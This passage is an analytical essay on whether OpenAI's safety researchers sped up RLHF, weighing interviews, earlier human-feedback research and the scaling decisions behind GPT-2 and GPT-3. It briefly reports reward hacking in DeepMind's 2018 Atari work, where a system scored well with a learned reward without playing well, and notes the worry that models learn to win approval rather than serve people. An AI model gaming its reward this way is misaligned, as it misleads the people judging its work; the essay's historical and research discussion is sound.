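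### Schulman as the replacement

Christiano's example of someone who would have done the work anyway is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who co-wrote the PPO paper and, according to his biography at Stanford HAI, led the creation of ChatGPT. Christiano says that Schulman's focus was reinforcement learning, and that he turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so even if RLHF hadn't existed. He adds that Schulman has similar taste in research, so he "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

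Schulman's interviews support the claim about language models. He told Patel that he already believed in scaling when OpenAI finished GPT-2, but wasn't convinced that it would revolutionize everything. He and his team changed what they were working on only after GPT-3. He told Chauhan that GPT-3 had blown him away, and that he realized the next frontier was making language models "actually useful". He doesn't mention the safety team as a reason in either interview.

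He also had a reason to move from there to human feedback. In the standard benchmarks, researchers write the reward in code. That doesn't work outside a simulator, so for any real use, he told Chauhan, people have to look at what the AI did and decide whether it was good or bad. This is close to the 2017 paper's reasoning, without the worries about powerful AI, and it is probably the best evidence that OpenAI would have reached RLHF without its safety researchers. Any reinforcement learning expert who wanted GPT-3 to be useful would have run into the same problem.

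But Schulman was describing this in 2022, after five years at a company where his colleagues had been training systems on human judgments. When Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked him in April 2023 how he got the idea of using RLHF for ChatGPT, he gave the safety team most of the credit. He told her that the 2017 paper was the first version that looked like OpenAI's current method, and that the safety team followed it up with work on summarization. That work came around the time GPT-3 finished training, and he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" because he saw the potential of the whole direction.

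Schulman's WebGPT project (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with citations, so that labelers could check claims on subjects they knew nothing about. He described the training to Chauhan as fairly standard and adapted from earlier work on human preferences. Two of the paper's 18 authors, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, had worked on the summarization paper. Even with an existing method and two of the people who had developed it, the WebGPT paper came out more than a year after GPT-3. A team that had to develop the method first would presumably have taken longer.

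His account of WebGPT's origins also suggests when he would have started on RLHF. Early in OpenAI's history, he and his colleagues worked on World of Bits, a project in which AI agents tried to use a web browser by looking at the pixels on the screen. It was far too early, so they dropped it for a few years and came back to the idea when they had good language models. If he had treated RLHF the same way, he would have started in 2020, when the models were good enough to be worth the trouble, and skipped the failed prototype and the copied summaries.

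ChatGPT isn't an independent example either. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort was instruction following, because it was deploying those models, and that chat was an alternative branch that people forgot about for a while. His team eventually mixed the data from the two. Schulman told Chauhan that he hadn't been a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and some details of the training. So the instruction-following work that contributed to ChatGPT came from a project led by the Alignment team. Without that team, Schulman would still have had his skills and his interest in GPT-3, but less data and no proven method.

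### Was Schulman a safety researcher too?

Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Schulman had a safety motivation himself. His best guess was that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to commercializing AI. Christiano doubted this because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things.

Habryka is right about Schulman's motivation. Schulman co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016. He told Chauhan that he totally agreed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, that AI systems should stay uncertain about what people want, and he saw RLHF as a practical way to achieve this. In 2022 he was working on models that criticize other models' answers to help people judge those answers, which is close to what Christiano had wanted RLHF for. He later moved to Anthropic to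 work on aligning language models.

The guess about what Schulman would have refused to do is much weaker. He told Manke that an AI takeover was quite unlikely, though something to be very careful about. He thought models trained to produce a single message that a reader approves of have no long-term goals, and he found the arguments that they might be dangerous anyway "a little far-fetched". A year later he told Patel that training with RLHF felt very safe. Someone who thinks a technique is both useful and safe has little reason to avoid it because it might sell. It may also be pointless to ask which motive was his real one. He defined alignment for Chauhan as getting a model to try to do the right thing, and his example was a raw language model that doesn't know you want the correct answer. On that definition, aligning GPT-3 and making it useful are nearly the same job.

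If everybody at OpenAI had stayed in place and only their fears about advanced AI had disappeared, Schulman would very likely have ended up training language models on human judgments. He might have done the same if the safety team had never existed, but his example can't establish this, because he had worked alongside that team since 2017. The team influenced even WebGPT. One critic of the project was surprised to learn how far people with mainly safety concerns had driven it, and Christiano thought OpenAI's decision to train it was unusually responsive to arguments about risk. RLHF teams at other organizations with no ties to Christiano would be much better evidence, and Habryka said he would be more impressed by them.

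Staff turnover at OpenAI also gives this case some support. Irving, Amodei and Christiano, the three people with the best claim to have started the RLHF work, had all left by early 2021, and the project continued under Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe. So by 2021 OpenAI did not need any one of the three. But Leike and Lowe had both worked on the earlier papers, and by then the method worked. The departures are therefore little evidence about 2017 to 2020, the years when OpenAI might have needed Christiano or Irving.

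### What Christiano's argument gives away

Christiano argued that doing things sooner matters, and this applies to his own work on RLHF. He compared calling inevitable work neutral to saying that scaling up language models made no difference to the arrival of very capable AI, because people would have done it anyway for other reasons. Almost nobody believes that, so the remaining question is how much sooner RLHF arrived because of him and his colleagues.

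He later told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, people would make up perhaps half to two-thirds of the lost time, because they would pick up the easy improvements faster. His estimate was for AI as a whole, and a single technique may behave differently. But suppose the safety team started two years before a replacement would have. Making up the same share would shrink that lead to between eight months and a year.

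Christiano's wild guess is that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, and put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10. This is consistent with a year's delay at OpenAI, because a company's first popular product could arrive a year late while the industry's overall progress hardly changed, especially if a competitor released a similar product in the meantime.

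His position is in tension with his claim, in the same 2023 post, that RLHF wasn't that important to the bottom line yet because imitation learning worked nearly as well and other hacky techniques could fix the obvious problems. If so, a product team in 2020 would have had little reason to choose RLHF over something simpler, and the commercial replacement he counts on would have come late. If RLHF was already valuable, somebody would have replaced him sooner, but the head start was also worth more to OpenAI. It is hard to see how the safety team's work could have been both easy to replace and of little consequence to the company.

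In a related complaint, Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF had defended it as counterfactually important and said it might well not happen otherwise. He also remembered Christiano arguing that RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercialization, since otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would never happen, only that doing it early was valuable. His answer is consistent, and the old argument may even have been right for 2018. But a lack of commercial interest in 2018 also suggests that nobody at OpenAI would have started then without the safety team.

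Starting early probably affected the form of OpenAI's models as well as their timing. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the whole stack from the instruction-following effort. Once a company has the code, the labelers and a staff who know the method, it usually trains the next model the same way. If a product team had first solved the problem by collecting better example answers, OpenAI would have had that process to reuse instead, and RLHF would have had to work better to replace it.

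### Leaving it to the product teams

Some people accept the replacement argument and conclude that safety researchers shouldn't have worked on RLHF. One LessWrong commenter sketched the reasoning, but said they hadn't thought about it enough to endorse it. In this argument, big AI companies will obviously train their systems on human feedback, because they need the systems to do what customers want, and people worry about advanced AI because they expect such training to be insufficient. Safety researchers should therefore leave RLHF to capabilities researchers and spend their limited time on the ways it might fail, such as a model learning to do whatever earns approval rather than what people want.

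Christiano replies to this sort of argument that the difficult problems are hard to work on before someone has built the basic solution. He argues that people can learn more about how a system fails by building it than by reasoning about it. He also thinks a safety community that avoided building anything useful would never learn how to make its ideas work in practice. This is a good answer if the product teams would have been slow, but if they would have built the basic solution within six months, little would have been lost by waiting.

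Another commenter accepted that safety researchers should generally prefer neglected problems, but noted that product teams wouldn't try everything. They had little reason, for example, to push a reward model's error rate extremely low, as the safety group Redwood Research was doing. The commenter added that using human feedback had only recently come to seem obvious. A decade earlier, people in the field were asking how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand. By 2022 it was natural to assume that companies would use human feedback, partly because OpenAI's safety team had shown that it worked. Leaving RLHF to product teams was reasonable advice for someone choosing a project that year, but in 2017 OpenAI had no product and therefore no product team.

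## Whether anyone else was building it

If RLHF was bound to appear, people with no connection to OpenAI should have been developing it too, and some were. Researchers had been training programs on human approval since at least 2008, and a group in Darmstadt published a summarizer trained on human ratings in the same month that OpenAI published one. But no company outside the circle of OpenAI's safety researchers and their collaborators seems to have published work applying RLHF to a large language model before ChatGPT came out. How much that proves depends partly on how well simultaneous invention can show that an invention was inevitable.

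### What a second inventor shows

Sociologists have used simultaneous invention as evidence of inevitability for about a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They thought that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even discoveries with one discoverer would usually have had others if scientists didn't drop projects after learning that somebody had already published the result.

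Merton still thought great scientists were important. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other people also made. None of the 32 depended on Kelvin, but it took about 30 other scientists to make them.

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out whatever nobody discovered. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that Merton's numbers look a lot like what chance would produce. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, another 80 will have three or more, and 368 will have none. So multiple discoveries can be common even when a third of the available discoveries go unmade, at least for a while.

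Thomas Kuhn raised a different problem in 1959. Historians credit about a dozen people with discovering the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century, but Kuhn found that they had said quite different things, which look like one discovery mainly to people who know how physics turned out. The number of people who invented RLHF similarly depends on how it is defined. Many people have invented "learning from human judgments", but very few invented RLHF if it means fine-tuning a large pretrained language model against a reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

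Independence also matters. In the example of the broken elevator, the neighbors' call at eleven wouldn't have shown that Ana's call was unnecessary if they had known about hers.

### Learning from approval before 2017

Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008) let people teach a program to play Tetris by watching it play and signaling approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

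Knox and Stone's reasons overlap with Christiano's. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they wanted people who can't program to be able to teach machines, and machines to make fewer costly mistakes while learning, since a self-driving car shouldn't learn by hitting barriers. They also noted, as the 2017 team later did, that people can judge behavior they can't demonstrate. They guessed that trainers would raise their standards as the program improved, which is close to the problem that made Christiano doubt scores.

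TAMER did not use reinforcement learning, however. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already taken an action's later effects into account, so the program can pick whichever action it predicts the trainer will approve of most. This is sensible when someone is watching each move, but less useful when a labeler judges a whole summary at the end and the training algorithm has to determine which words earned the rating.

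Comparisons came next, with Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their learner showed a judge two short runs from the same starting point, and the judge picked the one closer to the desired behavior. They kept the runs short because people find short clips easier to assess. But the judge was a program given the desired behavior in advance, so the experiments don't show whether the method works with people. The same year, Riad Akrour and colleagues published *APRIL*, which combined reinforcement learning with preferences between whole runs.

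Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's. Akrour's continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted combination of hand-coded features. The 2017 team trained robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and used no hand-coded features for Atari. By asking people to compare clips instead of whole runs, it collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

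Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They saw this as part of a recent trend, since other researchers had just scaled up methods that learn from demonstrations. In September 2017, three months after their paper, another group published a version of TAMER that used deep learning. Something like the 2017 paper would therefore probably have appeared within a year or two without Christiano. This doesn't settle whether anyone would then have applied the method to language, because researchers in this tradition mostly worked on games and robots.

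### Translations and chatbots

Other people were already working on language. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve the translation system with 148,000 of these ratings, but it didn't work. Three bilingual experts also rated a sample of the titles, and their ratings had no correlation with the shoppers'. Shoppers gave one translated title, for bean seeds, an average of 1 star, while the experts gave it 4.66.

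eBay's clicks were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the title by how much of it matched the search. Training on this signal improved the translations. They were also surprised by how hard it was to beat a much simpler method, which was to keep the translations with good feedback and train on them as if they were correct examples.

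eBay's work is useful evidence about what a company might have done without a safety team. In 2018 eBay had customers, a language product and human ratings. When the ratings turned out to be bad, its researchers found a signal in data the company was already collecting, so they didn't need to hire and train labelers. Using existing data was probably the right decision for eBay.

Two of the same researchers then tried better ratings. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had students rate translations on a five-point scale or choose between two. They trained reward models on the students' judgments, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the choices, and then tuned a translation system with reinforcement learning. This improved the system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard automatic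 measure of similarity to a reference translation. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, they found five-point ratings at least as reliable as comparisons, after correcting for each rater's habits.

That is most of RLHF, applied to text, 16 months before OpenAI published its own version. Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 2017 paper, so their work isn't fully independent, but they were continuing earlier translation research that had used simulated feedback. They saw "great potential for applications at larger scale". Even so, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), published two months after OpenAI's summarization paper, described learning from real-world human feedback as "scarcely researched".

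Cost was not always the obstacle. In 2017 a Montreal group had plenty of labels but no language model good enough to be worth training on them. For a chatbot contest that Amazon ran that year, the group collected almost 200,000 scores of possible replies from crowd workers (Serban, Sankar et al., 2018, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*), about three times as many judgments as OpenAI bought for either of its summarization datasets in 2019. The group also trained a model to predict how users would rate a conversation, and used it as a reward. But reinforcement learning only taught the chatbot to choose among replies from 22 separate programs, some of them quite primitive.

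Serban and colleagues mention related research by Ryan Lowe, then at McGill University, who had trained a model to predict people's scores for chatbot replies. Lowe later joined OpenAI and co-led the InstructGPT team. His reasons for training the earlier model on human judgments had more to do with evaluating chatbots than with advanced AI.

The drift penalty that OpenAI adopted also came from outside. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues, most of them connected with Google Brain or Cambridge, trained a network to write melodies by predicting the next note. They then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, while penalizing it for moving too far from what it had learned. The rules supplied the reward, so nobody had to judge the melodies during training.

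Three years later, Jaques was at MIT and using the same penalty on chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on how people reacted in conversation, rewarding replies that led users to write more, sound happier or type "ha". Without the penalty, their chatbot asked a question on every turn and made every reply as long as possible, but with it, the chatbot became polite and cheerful.

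Users could also vote on individual replies, but they rarely did, and chatbots trained on the votes did worse than those trained on users' apparent mood. Jaques and colleagues concluded that explicit labeling "does not scale" and cited the 2017 paper as an example. Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues published results using the same penalty and 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons per task. The MIT evidence came from optional votes, whereas OpenAI paid people to answer every question.

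This supports Christiano's recollection that most machine learning researchers considered expensive human judgments impractical. Jaques and colleagues knew about his method but decided against it, even though they worked on language and had invented the technique that keeps a language model's output from degrading under reinforcement learning.

### Böhm's summarizer

The closest anyone else came was *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, by Böhm, Gao and colleagues, published in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first results on language. Most researchers who applied reinforcement learning to summaries used a reward called ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The paper found that ROUGE and similar formulas were bad at ranking summaries of the same article. More than half of the summaries the formulas picked as good were not among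 those people rated highly.

They instead trained a reward model on human ratings that another group had already published. Crowd workers had rated 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Five summaries make ten pairs, so the ratings contained up to 5,000 comparisons. Fitting the reward model to these comparisons, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, worked better than training it to predict the ratings themselves.

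Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The new system averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems that had used ROUGE as their reward. The test was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper, but they do cite Kreutzer, who cites it, so it may have influenced them indirectly. They are still a very good example of a second inventor. To get better summaries, they trained a reward model on human judgments and used it for reinforcement learning, and they gave no sign of worrying about advanced AI.

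But in their system, reinforcement learning was used only to choose which sentences to take from the article. In one version, a separate program, not trained with reinforcement learning, rewrote them. OpenAI's model also learned to copy sentences, although it could have written anything. The table compares the language projects that used reinforcement learning with some kind of human feedback.

| Work | Feedback from people | What reinforcement learning trained | Aim |
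|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues | 199,678 scores of replies, plus users' ratings of conversations | A program that chose among 22 others | A chatbot people enjoy |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (eBay) | 148,000 star ratings; 164,065 clicks on search results | A translation system | Better product titles |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (students) | Ratings and comparisons of 800 translations | A translation system | Finding out which feedback is reliable |
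| Jaques and colleagues | Reactions in 14,232 exchanges | A chatbot that wrote its own replies | Learning from conversation without labels |
| Böhm and colleagues | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | A program that picked sentences | Summaries people like |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 comparisons per task | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | Making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks" |

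Ziegler and colleagues called Böhm's paper concurrent work. They said it studied news summaries in more detail, whereas they were interested in learning from human feedback more generally and with more computing power. Money explains this difference at least as well as OpenAI's safety goals do, although someone who only wants better summaries has less reason to build a general method. Böhm and colleagues used a pretrained language model called BERT to read the summaries and didn't fine-tune it, partly because that would have taken too much computing. OpenAI fine-tuned a larger model twice, once as the reward model and once to write the text.

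By late 2019, researchers outside OpenAI had most of the parts. Wilson's group had asked people to compare short clips, Jaques had the penalty, and Böhm's group had a reward model for text. The OpenAI team combined all of these with GPT-2, a role that resembles Kelvin's in Merton's account. Others could have supplied each part, but it would have taken several groups, which would then have had to find each other.

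### DeepMind's part

DeepMind and OpenAI did not discover RLHF separately. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI's rival had people who understood the method from the start.

The sequel, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), was also a joint paper, by four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, Irving and Amodei. They had noticed that comparisons give a system very little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of human work, and that a system which starts by moving at random often shows people nothing worth comparing. So they first trained a game-playing system to imitate an expert, and then improved it with a reward model. On most games where the expert's play helped, it helped a lot. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play almost never scores, the system made no progress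 with comparisons alone.

InstructGPT follows the same order, with imitation first and then a reward model. Leike worked on both, so this is one way DeepMind may have contributed to OpenAI's product.

Ibarz and colleagues also reported cases of reward hacking, in which the system scored well with the reward model without playing well. Leike, Legg and others at DeepMind explained their larger purpose the same year in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training systems on learned rewards to keep very capable AI aligned with what its users want. This is a safety plan quite similar to Christiano's.

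If Christiano had never joined OpenAI, Leike and Legg at DeepMind might well have developed the method without him, which counts against the claim that RLHF needed one particular person. But they were also concerned with safety, so this is little evidence that researchers without safety concerns would have developed it, as the argument for inevitability requires. DeepMind's work on the method also stayed with games while Irving was building a language team at OpenAI.

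Later examples have the same weakness. Irving was on the DeepMind team behind Sparrow, an RLHF-trained chatbot described in September 2022. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, which published its own RLHF-trained assistant in April 2022.

### Other companies before ChatGPT

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF couldn't have been overdetermined, because no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT appeared. He thought Anthropic shouldn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He said somebody could have done it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was almost two and a half years, counting from when the API opened in June 2020, which makes his point stronger.

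Habryka's claim needs one correction, because DeepMind had Sparrow two months before ChatGPT. But Irving worked on Sparrow, which is a reason to exclude it, just as with Anthropic's work. Without those two, the published record mostly supports Habryka's claim.

Google fine-tuned its capable chatbot, LaMDA, on human ratings without reinforcement learning. In May 2023 Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google published *SLiC-HF*, a way to train a language model on human preferences. They used comparisons from the dataset OpenAI had released with its summarization work and replaced PPO with a simpler method. In December 2023 Google's report on its flagship model, Gemini, described a full process with a reward model and reinforcement learning. By then Google had merged its main AI group with DeepMind, so even this isn't a clear case of independent development.

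Meta is a more informative case. In 2019 Braden Hancock and three researchers at Facebook, as the company was then called, had people tell a chatbot what it should have said, and trained it on their answers. Meta's first major model trained with RLHF was Llama 2, released in July 2023, which used more than a million human comparisons. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" says that many of the team at first preferred human-written examples, and that reinforcement learning had seemed obscure to language researchers. They changed their minds after seeing the results. Thomas Scialom, the paper's last author, had used reinforcement learning on summaries in 2019, so he came from the same field as Böhm, not from AI safety. Alibaba used RLHF for its Qwen chat models that September.

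People without a background in safety did take up RLHF after ChatGPT, and some of them had the right experience years earlier. The published record may miss private projects, and a paper can come out months after the work, but it would be surprising if Google or Meta had a good RLHF chatbot in 2022 and kept it secret long after ChatGPT's success.

We can't tell how many independent versions of RLHF OpenAI's papers prevented, because scientists may drop a project once someone else has published it, as Merton pointed out. But companies that wanted RLHF didn't have to reinvent it. Ziegler and colleagues had released code and some of their human labels in 2019. For three years, any large company could have started from these, and as far as the papers show, those without safety researchers in charge chose not to.

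Christiano would answer that RLHF wasn't yet worth much commercially, and that others would adopt it once it was. The dates fit this reasonably well, since Llama 2 came out less than eight months after ChatGPT. But Meta had OpenAI's papers to learn RLHF from and ChatGPT as evidence that the result would be popular. A product team at OpenAI in 2020, with no safety team to learn from, would have had neither.

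## Whether scaling led to RLHF or RLHF led to scaling

The argument that others would have replaced the safety researchers relies heavily on GPT-3, a powerful language model that customers found hard to use. Once OpenAI had it, the argument goes, somebody would have tried training it on human judgments. This assumes OpenAI would have had GPT-3 anyway. But Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, also led much of the work on scaling, which means making models larger and training them with more text and computing power. He has said he did it so that RLHF would work. If so, an OpenAI without its safety team might have got GPT-3 later, and a product team would have had nothing to fix until then.

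His claim holds up fairly well for GPT-2. For GPT-3, Amodei himself was probably more important, but RLHF was less so.

### What Anthropic's founders remember

Amodei made the claim in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published. Most of them had worked with him at OpenAI. They were recalling how GPT-2, then the research on scaling, then GPT-3 all worked surprisingly well. One of them said the group had liked language models because people worried at the time that a powerful AI system might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with us. A model that learned from human writing would have to pick up a lot of what people leave unsaid. Amodei then brought up RLHF on top of language models, which he called "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He said the models hadn't been smart enough for it until then.

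Chris Olah, another founder, gave a second reason. He said the scaling work was part of the safety team Amodei had started, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take the team and the problem of safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

The forecasts came from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. In 2022 Amodei gave the Future of Life Institute a simplified version in which each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by 0.1. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, which is almost seven doublings, so on his numbers the loss would fall by about 0.7. Researchers can measure the trend on small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it.

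They have much more trouble predicting what the huge model will be able to do. In Amodei's example, a model with 5 billion parameters always fails at adding two- or three-digit numbers, and one with 100 billion gets them right 70 or 80% of the time. He thought such jumps were a reason to do safety research on large models, because a dangerous ability might also appear suddenly.

People can use these forecasts to warn others about AI or to decide whether to buy a bigger computer. A LessWrong user who noticed Olah's remark suggested that it might be the most dramatic example ever of forecasting affecting the outcome.

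The founders have an obvious interest in saying that scaling was safety work from the start, since their safety company builds large language models. They were also friends reminiscing, with nobody there to disagree. "The whole reason" sounds like a loose conversational phrase, and Olah immediately added another reason.

Other sources support parts of the story, though. Geoffrey Irving's slides from April 2019 already list Foresight, the group that studied scaling, as part of the safety team. That was before GPT-3 and Anthropic, so Olah is very likely right about where the scaling research took place. Amodei's remark that the models weren't smart enough fits the failure of the 2017 LSTM prototype. The LessWrong user had also heard from an OpenAI employee that the company scaled its models partly for RLHF, but hadn't been sure it was true. This is hearsay, but it didn't come from the recorded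 conversation.

### What Amodei said in 2019

The best evidence for Amodei's claim comes from a 2019 interview, before he had a company of his own to defend. He told the journalist Karen Hao, who quotes him in *Empire of AI* (2025), that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". The model had to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences.

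GPT-1, which Alec Radford had developed in 2018, was too limited for this. Hao writes that Radford and Amodei therefore worked together, with Radford collecting a larger and more varied set of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. They were aiming for the 1.5 billion parameter version of GPT-2, one of the largest models in the industry at the time.

When Amodei gave that interview, ChatGPT was three years away and OpenAI had no API. He may still have been presenting his work favorably, since OpenAI then described itself as devoted to making AI safe and beneficial. But his colleagues acted as if he meant it. Irving's team published RLHF results on GPT-2 only seven months after OpenAI announced the model.

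Hao claims more broadly in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the same book, that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all "had begun as AI safety projects", as had their combination into large language models. She is very critical of people who fear AI catastrophe and compares them to preachers, so she has no obvious wish to flatter them. But she makes the claim while explaining why the safety researchers came to feel that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had co-opted their work, and people with that grievance are likely to remember the work as theirs.

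### Reasons that had nothing to do with RLHF

Her list leaves out generative pretraining, which means first training a model to predict text and then adapting it to other tasks. Radford introduced this at OpenAI for his own reasons. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled hearing that GPT's creator had worked on text generation because a capable system that mimics people would be safer than one trained with lots of reinforcement learning. Another replied that Radford's pretraining had no relationship to alignment and was a natural thing to do with the transformer, the design GPT uses, which ordinary language researchers at Google had invented. The first commenter looked into it and agreed.

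Hao's account is consistent with this. GPT-1 got very little attention, but OpenAI gave Radford more computing power because he had shown that the idea worked. So Radford could already train a larger model before Amodei got involved, and he presumably would have done so without him.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also believed in scale. When he read Google's paper on the transformer in 2017, he ran down the hall and told his colleagues to stop everything they were doing. He later directed the scaling of these models, at least officially.

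Amodei also came to believe in scaling without RLHF. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had formed his views gradually between 2014 and 2017, and RLHF plays no part in his account. In his first AI job, building a speech recognition system at Baidu, he tried adding layers to the neural network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and saw very consistent patterns. He assumed at first that these were peculiar to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and over the next few years Amodei saw the same patterns in robotics and the video game Dota. Radford's GPT-1 convinced him about language because a little further training could adapt it to many other tasks.

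He also told Patel why he thinks safety research needs large models. Debate, for example, is useful only if a person can follow and judge what the two models argue, and the models of 2018 weren't good enough for that. He made a similar point to the Future of Life Institute in 2022, comparing a large model to a computing cluster. He said it is blank infrastructure, and whether it is safe depends on what researchers do on top of it. But in that interview he also described his group's bet at OpenAI as safety research that treats scaling as a big part of the path to human-level AI. So he had at least two reasons to want bigger language models, and either might have been enough.

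If so, "the whole reason" is an exaggeration, but RLHF could still have affected when OpenAI scaled up. Hao writes that many people at OpenAI were skeptical of pure language research until GPT-2 made them reconsider. Radford's project had few supporters in 2018, and RLHF gave the safety team a reason to help with it. Those researchers might otherwise have spent the year on more experiments with simulated robots. GPT-2 would probably have come out without their help, though later or smaller.

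The safety team also needed Radford, because without GPT-1 Amodei would have had no promising language model to enlarge. The influence therefore went both ways in 2018 and 2019, since RLHF helped get GPT-2 built and researchers then used GPT-2 to get RLHF working on language.

### Why GPT-3 was so big

Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a larger model could be worse. Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay the release. He wanted OpenAI to get far enough ahead that it would have time to make its models safe before a less careful competitor caught up.

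Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand V100s, Nvidia's most powerful chips for training AI models, when people in the field considered a few dozen chips a lot. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand at once to train GPT-3. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that this would work, and some argued that scaling up more gradually would be more scientific and predictable. But the company's leaders supported him. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

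RLHF isn't among these reasons. It would have been a poor reason to build a model of this size, since GPT-3 is 26 times the size of the biggest model the summarization team used to get its good results in 2020. Paul Christiano's more ambitious plans did turn out to need much larger models than he had expected, but people learned this only after GPT-3 was built, so it can't have been a reason for building it.

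The safety researchers were still heavily involved. Tom Brown, one of the six people who wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, was first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Amodei worked on both papers, and he and Brown also worked on the January 2020 scaling laws paper. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and friend of Amodei's, led the research on scaling laws. All three later helped found Anthropic.

So the enormous jump in size seems to have depended a good deal on Amodei, and on an argument about safety that had little to do with RLHF. Without him, OpenAI would almost certainly still have built something bigger than GPT-2, since it already had a modestly larger version by April 2019. But the colleagues who wanted to scale up gradually would have been more likely to get their way.

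Amodei told Patel that in 2020, after seeing GPT-3, he wondered whether it would be more efficient to keep making models larger or to start adding reinforcement learning, perhaps as much as ordinary pretraining. He was talking about how to get a better model, so someone with no interest in safety could have had the same thought, but only once GPT-3 existed.

### Microsoft's money

Training GPT-3 required more money than OpenAI had as a nonprofit, and some evidence about how it got that money came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had known about its plans and sued too late.

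In a timeline it published during its dispute with Musk, OpenAI says he told it in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". The following March, it announced a company that could take investors' money. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board then approved a $2 billion investment but decided to start with $1 billion, hoping that the smaller amount would "press OpenAI to commercialize".

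Musk's lawyers would have chosen evidence that made OpenAI look like it had sold out, but OpenAI's own timeline also shows that it was under pressure to raise a lot of money. Amodei later wrote in private notes that everything around 2018 was "a rotating set of schemes to raise money". So Altman and Brockman had a good reason to want an impressive model whether or not anyone intended to use it for RLHF.

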